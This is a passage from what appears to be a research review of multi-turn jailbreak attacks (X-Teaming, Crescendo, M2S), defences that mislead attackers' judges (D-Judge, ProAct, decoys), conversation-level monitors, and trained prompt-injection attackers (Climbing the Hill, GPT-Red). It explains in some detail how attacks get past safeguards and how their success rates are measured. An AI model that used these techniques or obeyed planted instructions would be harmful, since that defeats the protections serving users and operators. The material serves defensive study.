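$$H = \min\{k : \tilde v_k \ge v - \varepsilon\}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{H}{T}$$

Suppose a five-message conversation got the Mars chatbot to withdraw its answer. The fourth message mentioned a textbook with a different number, and the fifth asked for the withdrawal. In a new conversation, the fifth message fails when sent alone but works when sent after the fourth. The effective horizon is therefore two messages, and its ratio to the conversation's length is 2/5 = 0.4. One X-Teaming conversation had the same ratio. Its score rose from 1 to the maximum of 5 over five messages. On replay,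 the last message alone scored 4, and the last two together scored 5.

Wei and colleagues ran X-Teaming, which writes each message after reading the last reply, and TROJail, whose attacker learned from live conversations. They gave each attack 200 requests and allowed at most five messages per conversation. For successful two-message conversations, the average ratio was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, and for longer ones it was about 0.5 to 0.6. Few of X-Teaming's successes took five messages, so the team ran it again on 1,500 requests and got 111 five-message successes, with an average ratio of 0.51.

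The higher figures for two-message attacks don't mean that those attacks depend more on their history. A two-message conversation can only have a ratio of 0.5, if the last message is enough, or 1, if it needs both. If a share $p$ needs only the last message, then

0.5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.73,

so *p* is 54%. For TROJail it is 64%. Counted in messages, X-Teaming's two-message attacks needed about 1.5 on average and its five-message attacks about 2.6.

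*Not All Turns Matter* also found about half of the earlier messages unnecessary in its removal test, but that test kept the target model's other earlier replies. Here the target model writes every reply again, and the messages often still work when the replies change.

However, the new replies come from the same model as the old ones and may resemble them closely. Scripts are less reliable on other models. When Russinovich and colleagues sent Crescendo's messages to models they weren't written for, the success rate ranged from at least 90% on one misinformation task to almost zero on two harder tasks.

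### Missing cases and lucky replays

Sometimes even the complete script fails to reach the original score again. Wei and colleagues call the effective horizon undefined in these cases, but they don't say how many there were or how they handled them in the averages. This is a serious gap, because these are the scripts that fell short when the model's replies changed.

If a fifth of the two-message X-Teaming attacks were undefined and the average left them out, the share that worked from the last message alone would be 43% of all successes, not 54%. Replays may fail fairly often. When Feng and colleagues replayed X-Teaming's final attempts against GPT-4o, only about half succeeded, though the judge was different. Fewer conversations would be undefined here, because a five-message script is tried at five lengths and has a chance to succeed at each.

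Those extra chances create another problem. Suppose a five-message script works 80% of the time in full, but each shorter version works only 20% of the time. The early messages clearly matter. With one try at each length, though, the chance that at least one of the four shorter versions works is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%.

Excluding undefined cases, the average ratio would be about 0.64, not far above the reported values. The ratio can also be too high by chance, when a short version that usually works fails its only try. That error tends to be smaller, because the next length up may still work. If every length worked 80% of the time, the average ratio would be 0.25 instead of the correct 0.2.

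The judge adds more randomness. GPT-4o scored the X-Teaming replays, and Feng and colleagues point out that language-model judges can score inconsistently even at zero temperature, the setting meant to make their output predictable. A short script can therefore pass because the judge scored it too high.

Wei and colleagues suggest repeated replays as an improvement. Replaying each length 20 times, for example, would give a success rate for every length, including the complete script. I trust the finding that many early messages are unnecessary on replay, but not the exact figure of one half.

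### What the dropped messages were for

A message that the final script doesn't need may still have helped the attacker find the necessary ones. In the Mars case, the chatbot's answer about telescopes might have prompted the program to bring up the textbook. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and say their measurements apply only once an attacker has found the later messages. So we can't tell from the ratio whether an open-loop attacker could have written the short script from the start.

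Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, provide evidence that attackers learn from messages later deleted from the target model's conversation. Their attacker, R³, deletes an exchange unless it raises the judge's score above the previous best, but keeps a note of what it tried and why it failed. With five attempts of up to 20 queries each, R³ succeeded on 42.2% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4o. GOAT, the best of the three rival attacks, succeeded on 15.6% with the same limits.

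Novikova and colleagues removed parts of the system and found that most of the gain came from remembering the rejected exchanges. A script taken from R³'s final conversation would leave out those exchanges, even though the attacker used them to find the messages in the script.

An average ratio also hides conversations that do need their first message. In the three-message Crescendo example described earlier, the last message rarely worked without the first, and the second succeeded only 36.2% of the time without it.

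A target model's internal activity may explain why one earlier message is often enough. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* examined five successful Crescendo conversations. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B only the last few exchanges, with the original replies, and applied a classifier to the model's internal activity to estimate how strongly it represented the final reply as harmful. In most cases, this estimate fell sharply when they included two exchanges instead of one, and it tended to fall further as they added more. Five conversations are a small sample, and the classifier may be detecting something other than harmfulness.

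### Restarting failed attacks from a shorter history

Wei and colleagues also used short scripts to rescue attacks that had failed. After five unsuccessful messages, the attacker got up to five more and continued in one of three ways:

- **Full history:** it continued the failed conversation.
- **Best turn:** it went back to the highest-scoring reply and kept everything before it.
- **Shortened history:** it went back to the same point, but kept only the shortest list of messages that regained that score in a new conversation. If no shorter list did, it kept them all.

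The test used 159 HarmBench requests. The last three columns show how many percentage points the extra messages added to X-Teaming's success rate:

| Target model | Success after five messages | Full history | Best turn | Shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 67.9% | 13.2 | 15.7 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 10.1 | 11.3 | 15.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 10.7 |
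| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 10.1 | 13.2 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2 | 11.3 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 8.2 | 8.2 | 17.0 |
| Average | 41.3% | 8.8 | 10.5 | 17.4 |

The shortened history did best on every model. It also did best with ActorBreaker, adding 19.2 points on average, compared with 14.2 for each of the other two methods. The attack is still closed-loop, because the attacker resumes reading replies after replaying the short script.

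The best-turn and shortened-history methods differ in how much history they keep, which Wei and colleagues say is the only difference. But the shortened history also comes with new replies, which the program accepts only if they score at least as well as the old one. Finding these replies takes extra queries to the target model, which don't count towards the five extra messages.

With X-Teaming, the shortened history used slightly fewer total queries per request than the full history (16.3 compared with 17.1), but with ActorBreaker it used more (8.6 compared with 6.1). These totals don't settle the comparison, because an attack stops when it succeeds, so a more successful method tends to use fewer queries. A fairer comparison would also replay the complete list of messages up to the best turn, with new replies and the same number of tries.

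Independent evidence suggests that a model's old replies can interfere with its new ones. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that models in ordinary chats often answered as well from only the last exchange as from the full history, and that errors in old replies sometimes carried over into new ones. They also classified 36.4% of users' later messages as self-contained, which makes it less surprising that many attack messages work without their history.

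*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models on 48 harmless reasoning tasks each. Keeping the model's earlier replies in the conversation lowered the final success rate of GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B. With those replies included, Mistral tended to keep replying that it needed more information when it should have answered. A chatbot that has already refused or hedged may similarly keep doing so, and starting a new conversation would avoid this.

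### Less training credit for early messages

If the last few messages can reproduce a success, the earlier ones may deserve less credit in training. TROJail gives every message equal credit for the final result. Wei and colleagues kept full credit for messages within the effective horizon and reduced it to 10%, 20% or 30% for earlier ones. They trained attackers against three target models and used HarmBench to choose the best fraction for each. Across HarmBench and two other sets of requests, ASR@3 rose by an average of 6.9 points.

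Completely removing the credit helped in five of the nine combinations of target model and request set and hurt in the other four. This fits the idea that early messages help the attacker discover later ones.

The size of the gain is doubtful, however, because small changes in the fraction had large and irregular effects. These are the results on StrongREJECT, one of the request sets, for attackers trained against Llama 3.1 8B:

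| Credit for early messages | ASR@3 |
|---|---|
| 100% (original TROJail) | 84.4% |
| 30% | 58.8% |
| 20% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 90.2% |
| None | 75.1% |

Against Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, 30% worked best, while 10% and 20% did worse than the original on HarmBench. Averaging over all three fractions, instead of taking the best for each target model, shrinks the overall gain from 6.9 points to 0.4.

Some of the 6.9 points may therefore come from lucky training runs. The published error margins cover repeated tests of the attackers, not repeated training. Testing the chosen attackers on two more sets of requests doesn't rule out luck either, since an attacker from a lucky training run would probably do well on those too.

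Wei and colleagues also shortened the range of rewards used to train TurnGate, a defence that decides at each turn whether to block the conversation. After they adjusted the blocking threshold, TurnGate scored 0.661 out of 1 when they trained each decision only on its own reward, and 0.664 when they also used all later rewards. TurnGate read the whole conversation in both cases, so the similar scores don't mean that a monitor can ignore early messages.

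### M2S: putting the whole conversation in one message

Wei and colleagues drop early messages but leave the rest as separate turns. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, instead put all the attacker's messages in one prompt, so the target model doesn't reply between them. Their method, M2S ("multi-turn to single-turn"), uses three fixed templates, which arrange the messages as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside a short Python program.

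Ha and colleagues used 537 conversations in which people had successfully jailbroken a model. The baseline appears to be a replay too, with each test model writing its own replies to the original messages. GPT-4o judged the results:

| Target model | Separate messages | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python list | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
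| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 88.8% | 87.5% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's headline range, 70.6% to 95.9%, comes from the last column, where M2S gets three attempts per conversation and the original messages get one. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that this is a best case. Used individually, the templates beat the original messages in six of the 12 comparisons, once by only 0.1 points. A single template improves the result by about 2 points on average, compared with 11 for the best of three.

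The table counts any reply that scores at least 0.25 out of 1 for harmfulness. Single templates look weaker if only a perfect score counts. By that standard, a single template beats the separate messages in just two of the 12 comparisons. The safety filter Llama Guard 3 rated 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, but only 57% to 59% of the combined prompts from any one template.

Even so, many of these attacks worked without any intermediate replies. Similarly, researchers studying Crescendo's internal effects pasted a whole conversation, including the replies, into one user message. The model's internal activity hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. An attacker would already need those replies, whereas M2S leaves them out.

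Some tactics, such as asking the model to continue from its own refusal, should depend on the model's actual replies. Ha and colleagues list this tactic among those that become less effective in a single prompt, but their evidence is weak. Of the 18 cases that used it, one fell from a high score to zero when converted to a single prompt, while two rose from zero to a high score.

In a follow-up, *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent new templates and raised the threshold for success to 0.70. On GPT-4.1, 44.8% of the prompts succeeded. The success rates were 47.5% and 37.5% for the two new templates and 52% for both the bulleted and Python lists, so the search produced no clearly better template.

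Kim and colleagues then sent 500 prompts to each of five models. About 65% succeeded on Qwen3 235B, 64% on GPT-4.1 and 47% on Claude Sonnet 4, but none succeeded on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two attacks that read replies, CrescendoX and TRACE, have had some success against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respectively, though with different requests and judges. Kim and colleagues didn't replay the original conversations as separate messages on these models, so the failures could come from the single-prompt format or from the messages themselves.

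## D-Judge: a defence that misleads attackers who read replies

The company running a target model controls the text that the attacker's judge reads, though it can't change the judge itself. *D-Judge*, published in June 2026 by several of the people behind MT-JailBench, uses this control to defend the model, rewriting every reply so that the meaning stays the same but the attacker's judge scores it wrongly.

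### How one rewrite misleads an attacker

In the Mars case, suppose the tester's program claims that a textbook gives a different number of moons. The chatbot keeps its answer and writes, "Mars has two moons. Your textbook seems to contain a mistake." D-Judge changes this to "There does seem to be a mistake here, in your textbook. Mars has two moons." Both versions make the same claims, but the second begins as if the chatbot were apologizing.

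The program's judge would have given the original reply 1 out of 5, but it gives the rewrite 3 because it mistakes the opening for a partial withdrawal. The program therefore moves on, telling the chatbot that it has admitted a mistake and asking it to withdraw its answer. The chatbot has admitted no mistake, so it repeats the answer.

The wrong score also hinders the attack afterwards. X-Teaming, as rebuilt for these tests, advances only when a reply scores higher than the best so far. The next reply must now score above 3 instead of above 1, so the program uses its retries to reword a message that starts from a false premise. If the judge had given the rewrite a 5, the program would have stopped and reported success.

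The real rewriter makes replies look more harmful, not more apologetic. It is a small model, Qwen3 4B, which the researchers trained on pairs of replies with the same meaning but different scores from the safety filter Llama Guard. A defender doesn't know which judge an attacker uses, so the rewriter learns only which of two wordings looks more harmful, not how to reach a particular score. A second model, the Semantic Gate, checks that the original and the rewrite each imply the other. If they don't, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

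Misleading feedback can be worse than none. In the first section's invented example, the tester who read replies succeeded 58% of the time and the script 46%. If she mistakes every firm reply for a hedge, she sends the scripted message either way, and her chance falls to 46%. If she also mistakes half of the hedges for a full withdrawal and stops there, it falls to

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.25.

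### D-Judge's results

The main test used GPT-4o as the target model and 159 HarmBench requests:

| Attack | No defence | With D-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 81.8% | 12.0% |
| Chain of Attack | 75.5% | 6.3% |
| X-Teaming | 73.0% | 17.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 37.1% | 2.5% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 24.1% | 5.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 8.6% |

The best of ten other defences, a filter that checks each turn separately, only reduced the average to 40.4%. Most of D-Judge's effect doesn't depend on its special training, since GPT-4.1-mini did nearly as well, at 12.3%, when used as the rewriter with carefully chosen instructions.

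These figures probably overstate the effect on the original attacks, because the researchers gave all five the same flow control, which uses the judge's score to decide when to retry. The original Crescendo depends less on the score.

Rewriting only the first reply substantially reduced X-Teaming's success, presumably because every later reply had to beat the inflated first score. In another test, the researchers left the scores alone but made X-Teaming move on from some turns that hadn't improved its score. The more often it had to do this, the less often it succeeded, so it does rely on its scoring loop.

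D-Judge also reduced X-Teaming's success rate on other target models, from 88.6% to 20.1% on Llama 3.3 70B, from 71.1% to 25.2% on Qwen3 30B, from 60.4% to 7.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and from 11.0% to 2.6% on GPT-5.4.

The attacker's choice of judge matters more. With a four-point scale and GPT-4o as the judge, D-Judge cut X-Teaming's success rate from 51.6% to 6.4%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rate fell only from 65.2% to 34.8%. Attackers choose their own judges, so the second result better indicates what a determined attacker could do.

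Warning the judge that replies might be rewritten didn't help the attacker, but continuing after a top score raised X-Teaming's success against the defence from 17.0% to 30.8%. *D-Judge* doesn't report a test that combines this change with a stronger judge, though that seems the obvious next step for an attacker.

If judges learn to discount alarming language, a defender can instead rewrite replies to look less harmful. This version cut X-Teaming's success rate from 73.0% to 34.8%.

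### The cost to ordinary users

D-Judge also rewrites replies to ordinary users, because it doesn't try to detect attacks. On MT-Bench, a set of everyday tasks, GPT-4's average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. Writing fell from 9.65 to 8.25 and humanities from 9.95 to 8.65, while coding and maths didn't fall. The real loss may be smaller, because a language model scores the MT-Bench replies and D-Judge is trained to mislead models that score replies. On IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a reply follows instructions, no score fell by more than a point. But IFEval doesn't test whether an essay reads well, so it can't show how much the writing suffers.

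The rewriter generates text at 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs 1.5 attempts on average in ordinary conversations. For a reply of 300 tokens, that adds

300 × 0.0054 × 1.5 ≈ 2.4 seconds,

plus the time the gate takes. The gate compares complete texts, so the chatbot also couldn't display its reply word by word as it writes.

I'm more worried about the rewrites. The rewriter is told to remove warnings and hedges, and the gate has to catch any change of meaning. When people checked a sample of 100 rewrites, they agreed with 90% of the gate's approvals, so roughly one approved rewrite in ten changed how much usable information the reply gave. In one published example, the rewriter turned a statement that some people break copyright law into an instruction to break it, and the gate approved the change. The success rates don't include any harm added this way, because the researchers scored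 the target model's original replies.

### ProAct's fake successes

Among the other defences that mislead automated attackers, ProAct has the broadest evidence. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests it against four attacks on six target models, using four sets of requests. ProAct acts only when the target model refuses, replacing the refusal with a harmless fake, such as a string of meaningless code presented as the requested instructions. It revises the fake until its own judge accepts it. The attacker's judge then reports success and the attack stops.

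On HarmBench, ProAct cut X-Teaming's success rate from 100% to 9% on GPT-oss-20B and from 77% to 13% on GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 99% to 64% on Qwen2.5 32B. With ProAct, success was below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations of attack, target and request set, including 18 where it was already below 5% without the defence. On one of the request sets, about 69% of successful defences occurred because the attack stopped early on a fake reply.

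ProAct did less well in the GPT-4o test above, which its rivals ran, lowering the average from 58.3% to 42.4%. X-Teaming's rate fell from 73.0% to 43.0%, but Crescendo's fell only from 81.8% to 72.9%. Crescendo is designed to avoid refusals, which gives ProAct fewer chances to act.

ProAct adds little to ordinary requests, about 374 tokens to read and three or four to write. Zhao and colleagues also found no change on IFEval and conclude that ProAct preserves the model's usefulness. But IFEval contains few requests that a model would refuse. If the model mistakenly refused a legitimate question, the user would get a fake answer instead, which is worse than an honest refusal.

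### What misleading replies do to a script

*D-Judge* doesn't test the defence against any fixed script, so its effect on one has to be inferred. Its researchers concede that the defence is unlikely to work against prompts that an attacker has already perfected on other models. SEMA's scripts fit that description, because they are trained against Llama 3.1 8B and then sent to other models. So would a closed-loop attack run on an undefended model and then replayed, since Wei and colleagues found that such messages often work again unchanged.

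A wrong score can't change a script's next message. D-Judge also keeps the meaning of each reply, so if the script gets the target model to answer the request, the answer still reaches the attacker.

The rewriting could still affect a script through the conversation history. A program that uses a model through an API normally sends back the earlier replies with each new message, and here those would be the rewritten replies. Since models tend to follow patterns in their own recent text, a history of bolder, less hedged replies might make a script slightly more likely to succeed, and rewriting in the other direction might make it less likely. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, though a few replays of SEMA's scripts would be enough to do so.

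Misleading replies can also interfere between attempts. Someone who sends 50 scripts has to find out which ones worked, and usually leaves that to a judge. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, work out what this is worth to a defender. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a filter misses a harmful reply, and $\gamma$ the chance that the attacker's judge accepts a decoy. Assume the worst for the defender, namely that every prompt would work without the filter and that the attacker's judge never overlooks a real success. If the filter answers with plain refusals, an attacker who makes $N$ independent attempts succeeds with probability

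$$1-(1-\beta)^N$$

If the filter answers with decoys, and the attacker has time to check only $K$ apparent successes by hand, the probability is at most

$$1-(1-p)^K, \qquad p=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\gamma(1-\beta)}$$

where $p$ is the share of apparent successes that are real. Suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful replies and decoys fool the judge 80% of the time. With plain refusals, 100 attempts succeed with probability 99.4%. With decoys, an attacker who checks one apparent success has about a 6% chance, and one who checks ten has up to 47%. A single script sent once gets past the filter 5% of the time in both cases, so the decoys add nothing there.

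Soosahabi and Namsani also ran real attacks on 50 requests, using a decoy writer they call CMPE. PAIR had five real successes against plain refusals and none against decoys. The decoys ended 43 of its 50 runs on one target model and 47 on another.

D-Judge might also hinder open-loop attackers such as SEMA while they train against the defended model, by distorting the scores they learn from, but this too is untested.

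*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on scripts. The defence gives vague or misleading answers to messages it flags as malicious. On 100 prepared adversarial conversations of 3 to 10 turns, the paper reports an average reduction in attack success of about 69% compared with other defences. Against a prepared conversation, most of the benefit must come from withholding the real answer, which a plain refusal would also do.

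| Defence | When it acts | What it sends | Does it keep a harmful answer from a script? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Judge | on every reply | the same content in different words | no |
| ProAct | after a refusal | a fake success | no, the target had already refused |
| CMPE | when a filter flags a reply | a decoy | yes, if the filter catches it |
| HoneyTrap | when a message looks malicious | a vague or misleading answer | yes, if it recognises the attack |

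A decoy that ends with a question could also help expose a script. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) describes a bait model that asks follow-up questions to draw out a user's intentions. A script can't answer them, so a monitor might flag a user who ignores every question as suspicious, although many real people ignore them too.

### Judging the whole conversation

A defence that looks for harm in the conversation itself doesn't depend on the attacker reading replies. TurnGate, which Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One Turn Too Late*, checks the conversation so far and the reply the target model is about to send. It blocks the first reply that would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful goal. Checking the reply matters because the same messages can be safe if the target model answers in general terms and dangerous if it supplies the details.

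Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on recorded attacks and on harmless conversations that use similar technical vocabulary. In new recorded attacks, it blocked the right reply 41.4% of the time and an earlier one 40.9% of the time, and missed the remaining 17.7%. An early block still stops the attack, so TurnGate stopped about 82% of them. Llama Guard missed nearly all of these attacks. TurnGate also blocked 16.6% of the harmless conversations, though these were deliberately hard cases.

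The recorded messages can't change after a block, so this test reasonably approximates a scripted attack, although an adaptive attacker wrote the messages. A live attacker, which could go back after a block and try another route, did better. It succeeded on 26% of requests with one round of five attempts and on nearly 68% with five rounds. Some of that rise comes from having more attempts, which a tester with many scripts would also have. But an attacker that reads replies also learns from each block which route to abandon.

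TurnGate is weaker on subjects it wasn't trained on, whichever way the attacker writes. When Shen and colleagues trained it only on chemistry, it missed half of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% when they trained it on cybersecurity.

Two older whole-conversation defences barely helped in the D-Judge tests, where attacks succeeded 50.2% and 54.2% of the time on average, compared with 58.3% without a defence. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better classifier, which scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. However, labelling whole conversations doesn't teach a defence when to step in. A version of TurnGate trained only on such labels blocked 39% of the harmless conversations. *SpecGuard* (2026) objects that these defences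 never state their rules explicitly, and proposes written rules that a program can check against an ongoing conversation.

Detection and misdirection can also work together. In the ProAct tests, a filter on the target model's output cut X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-4.1-mini from 77–98%, depending on the request set, to 8–26%. Adding ProAct's fakes reduced it to 0–2%. The same filter would apply to replies to a script sent once, but the fakes would not affect that kind of attack.

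## Prompt injection: text fixed before the target reads it

The attacks described so far all arrive as chat messages. But language models also work as agents, using tools to search the web, read email or run commands, and much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions where an agent will read them.

Suppose a teacher asks an agent to look up how many moons Mars has and add the answer to a quiz. A prankster has added a line to a page the agent opens, telling it to enter three. If the agent hesitates, the prankster can't reword the line, because it is already on the page. A single injection is therefore normally open-loop. A website could in principle serve new text in response to the agent's actions, but most injections in this section are single pieces of text.

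The prankster could still have practised by running a copy of the agent at home, trying 50 versions of the line and posting the best one. Injection removes only the feedback that arrives during the real attack, not feedback from earlier attempts or training.

### Defences tested only on fixed attacks

Defences look much weaker when attackers have practised against them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

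They argue that the original tests were too easy. Some developers had reused old attack prompts that people wrote for other models before the defence existed. Others had run a general-purpose automated attack with a small budget and hadn't adjusted it to the defence. A defence that blocks a known prompt may not block a variation on it.

Nasr and colleagues' own automated attacks work in a loop. A program proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to produce better candidates. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising candidates. In the reinforcement-learning version, training also adjusts the model that writes the candidates. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack that seemed most likely to work.

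The fixed injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on example injections, the fixed injections succeeded 2% of the time and the search attack 96%. Circuit breakers, the jailbreak defence that had held various single-message attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%, failed against the reinforcement-learning attack on every HarmBench request.

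The search could beat a defence without information about how it worked. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since those actions must come from the planted text. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the method and 95% of the time with full details of it.

These are good reasons to distrust a defence that has been tested only against fixed attacks. But they don't show how much feedback alone helps, because far more effort also went into the adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

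Like SEMA's training, the search learns from replies but produces text that is fixed before anyone uses it, so "adaptive" here also means something different from "closed-loop".

People did even better than the programs in an online competition that Nasr and colleagues held with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants beat every scenario in a selected set, while the search attack beat 69%. Hundreds of people make many more attempts than one run of a program and think of more kinds of attack, so these figures don't show how one person would compare with one program.

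### Climbing the Hill: practising on harder targets

Searching for a new text each time takes a lot of compute. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to write injections without a search. The attacker model receives the user's task, the action it should make the agent take, and a description of where its text will appear. It writes one text, which a program inserts into the page or tool output. The text scores 1 if the agent carries out the action and 0 otherwise.

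The difficulty is getting started. The training algorithm, PISmith, is a variant of GRPO, so a group of texts that all fail gives it no success to reinforce, as in SEMA's training. When each text succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that a group of $K$ texts contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

In groups of 16 texts, for example, only about 0.16% of groups contain anything to learn from if one text in 10,000 works, compared with about 28% if one in 50 works. When Yin and colleagues trained directly against GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's stronger models, the finished attacker never succeeded.

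They get around this by raising the difficulty in stages. The tasks stay the same, but the attacker practises first on GPT-5-nano, then on the tougher GPT-5.6 Luna and finally on Terra. Before each stage, they check whether the attacker ever succeeds against the next target.

The middle stage, practice on Luna, was essential. After practising only on GPT-5-nano, the attacker failed in all 1,800 trials against Terra. After practising on Luna as well, it succeeded in about 34 (1.9%), spread over 11 of the 180 training tasks. Those successes were enough for further training to raise its ASR@10 on Terra to 45.0%, compared with 1.6% for an attacker that skipped Luna.

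The first stage mattered just as much. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano cut the final ASR@10 on Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%. In the one case whose texts Yin and colleagues published, the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini told the agent to abandon the user's task, an instruction that a stronger model easily recognises as suspicious. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano made the extra action look like part of that task. As with TROJail, training against an easy target seems to produce attacks that fail against other models.

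Yin and colleagues then tested the finished attacker on six models it had never trained against. The tests used all 560 cases in AgentDyn, a set of agent tasks involving GitHub, shopping and daily life. The static baseline is one generic injection, sent once:

| Target model | Static baseline, one attempt | Untrained attacker, ASR@10 | Trained attacker, one attempt | Trained attacker, ASR@10 | Trained attacker, ASR@10 without GitHub |
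|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 47.3% | 31.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 14.2% | 35.5% | 30.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 22.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.6% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4% | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B with SecOPD | 3.6% | 0.0% | 49.0% | 87.1% | 90.5% |

SecOPD is a defence that trains a model to resist adaptive injections. The last column leaves out the GitHub cases because the attacker had trained on them, though against other target models. Without them, the attacker's success rate falls by about a third on GPT-6 Luna and by nearly half on GLM-5.3-flash, but it remains far above both baselines.

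Someone who ran only the static baseline would have concluded that five of these models were safe from injection. The trained attacker's texts are also fixed when the agent reads them, and the attacker knows nothing about the new target, so its advantage must come from training. SEMA, by contrast, trained only against Llama 3.1 8B, and its scripts barely worked on recent models, which again suggests that a strong training target helps.

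The practice carries over less well to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in that family, on which the same attacker had an ASR@10 of only 7.3%. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train against Sol, but they continued training against Muse Spark 1.2, and ASR@10 on that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. The resulting attacker also reached 73.9% on Muse Spark 1.3, a newer version that Meta had described as more resistant.

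None of the comparisons includes an attacker that tests and revises its text on the new target. The results support training on strong models, but they don't show whether another 4B attacker with access to the target's replies would do better.

### GPT-Red: testing drafts before submitting one

OpenAI's attacker does have that access. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. They trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and the target models learn from each other's successes. A round of training on an injection goes like this:

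1. A program picks a task, a target model, a goal for the attacker and a place where the attacker may put text, such as one email or search result.
2. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest request and the original contents of that place.
3. It writes a draft and tries it on the target model. It gets back some combination of the target's actions, the probabilities the target gave to its words, and verdicts from judge models. It can revise the draft and try again, within a limit.
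4. It submits a final text. The program throws away the trial runs, checks that the text follows the rules and inserts it into the task, which the target then continues.
5. Training rewards GPT-Red if the target does what the attacker wanted. It rewards the target for resisting and finishing the user's task.

As the targets learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another, so self-play gradually raises the difficulty, as Yin and colleagues did by choosing their targets in order. An attacker trained against a single target often learned only a narrow set of tactics, so Wallace and colleagues used many targets with different weaknesses.

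If an attempt means preparing and submitting one text, GPT-Red reads replies within a single attempt in step 3. But it can't revise the text in response to the agent that finally reads it. In the first section's terms, the trial runs provide feedback between conversations, much like PAIR's. Some training uses conversations with several turns, where GPT-Red can build on the target's answers, but Wallace and colleagues say it has had less practice at those.

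The two attackers therefore get their information at different times:

| | *Climbing the Hill* | *GPT-Red* |
|---|---|---|
| During training | no replies; each text's score adjusts the model | results of its trial runs; the final text's reward adjusts the model |
| Between attempts | nothing | normally nothing; lessons from earlier attempts in one ten-task test |
| Within one attempt, before submission | the task, the goal and where the text will go | the same kind of information, plus the target's responses to each draft |
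| After the agent starts reading the final text | nothing it can use | nothing it can use |

Wallace and colleagues also tested the effect of feedback by giving a general model with no attack training the same number of queries under two conditions. In one, it made independent attempts. In the other, it saw the result of each attempt before making the next. The attempts that built on earlier results succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

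This result differs from what He and colleagues found on Llama 3.1 8B, where random changes to a request overtook a feedback-guided search after 100 calls. Their two methods generated prompts in different ways, whereas the same model wrote both sets in the OpenAI test. The OpenAI tasks were direct injections, in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. The result may not hold for text hidden in a web page, but it is good evidence that feedback between drafts is useful.

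### People, prompted models and GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios. It found a working attack in 84% of them, versus 13% for the human competitors, according to OpenAI's post about the project, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

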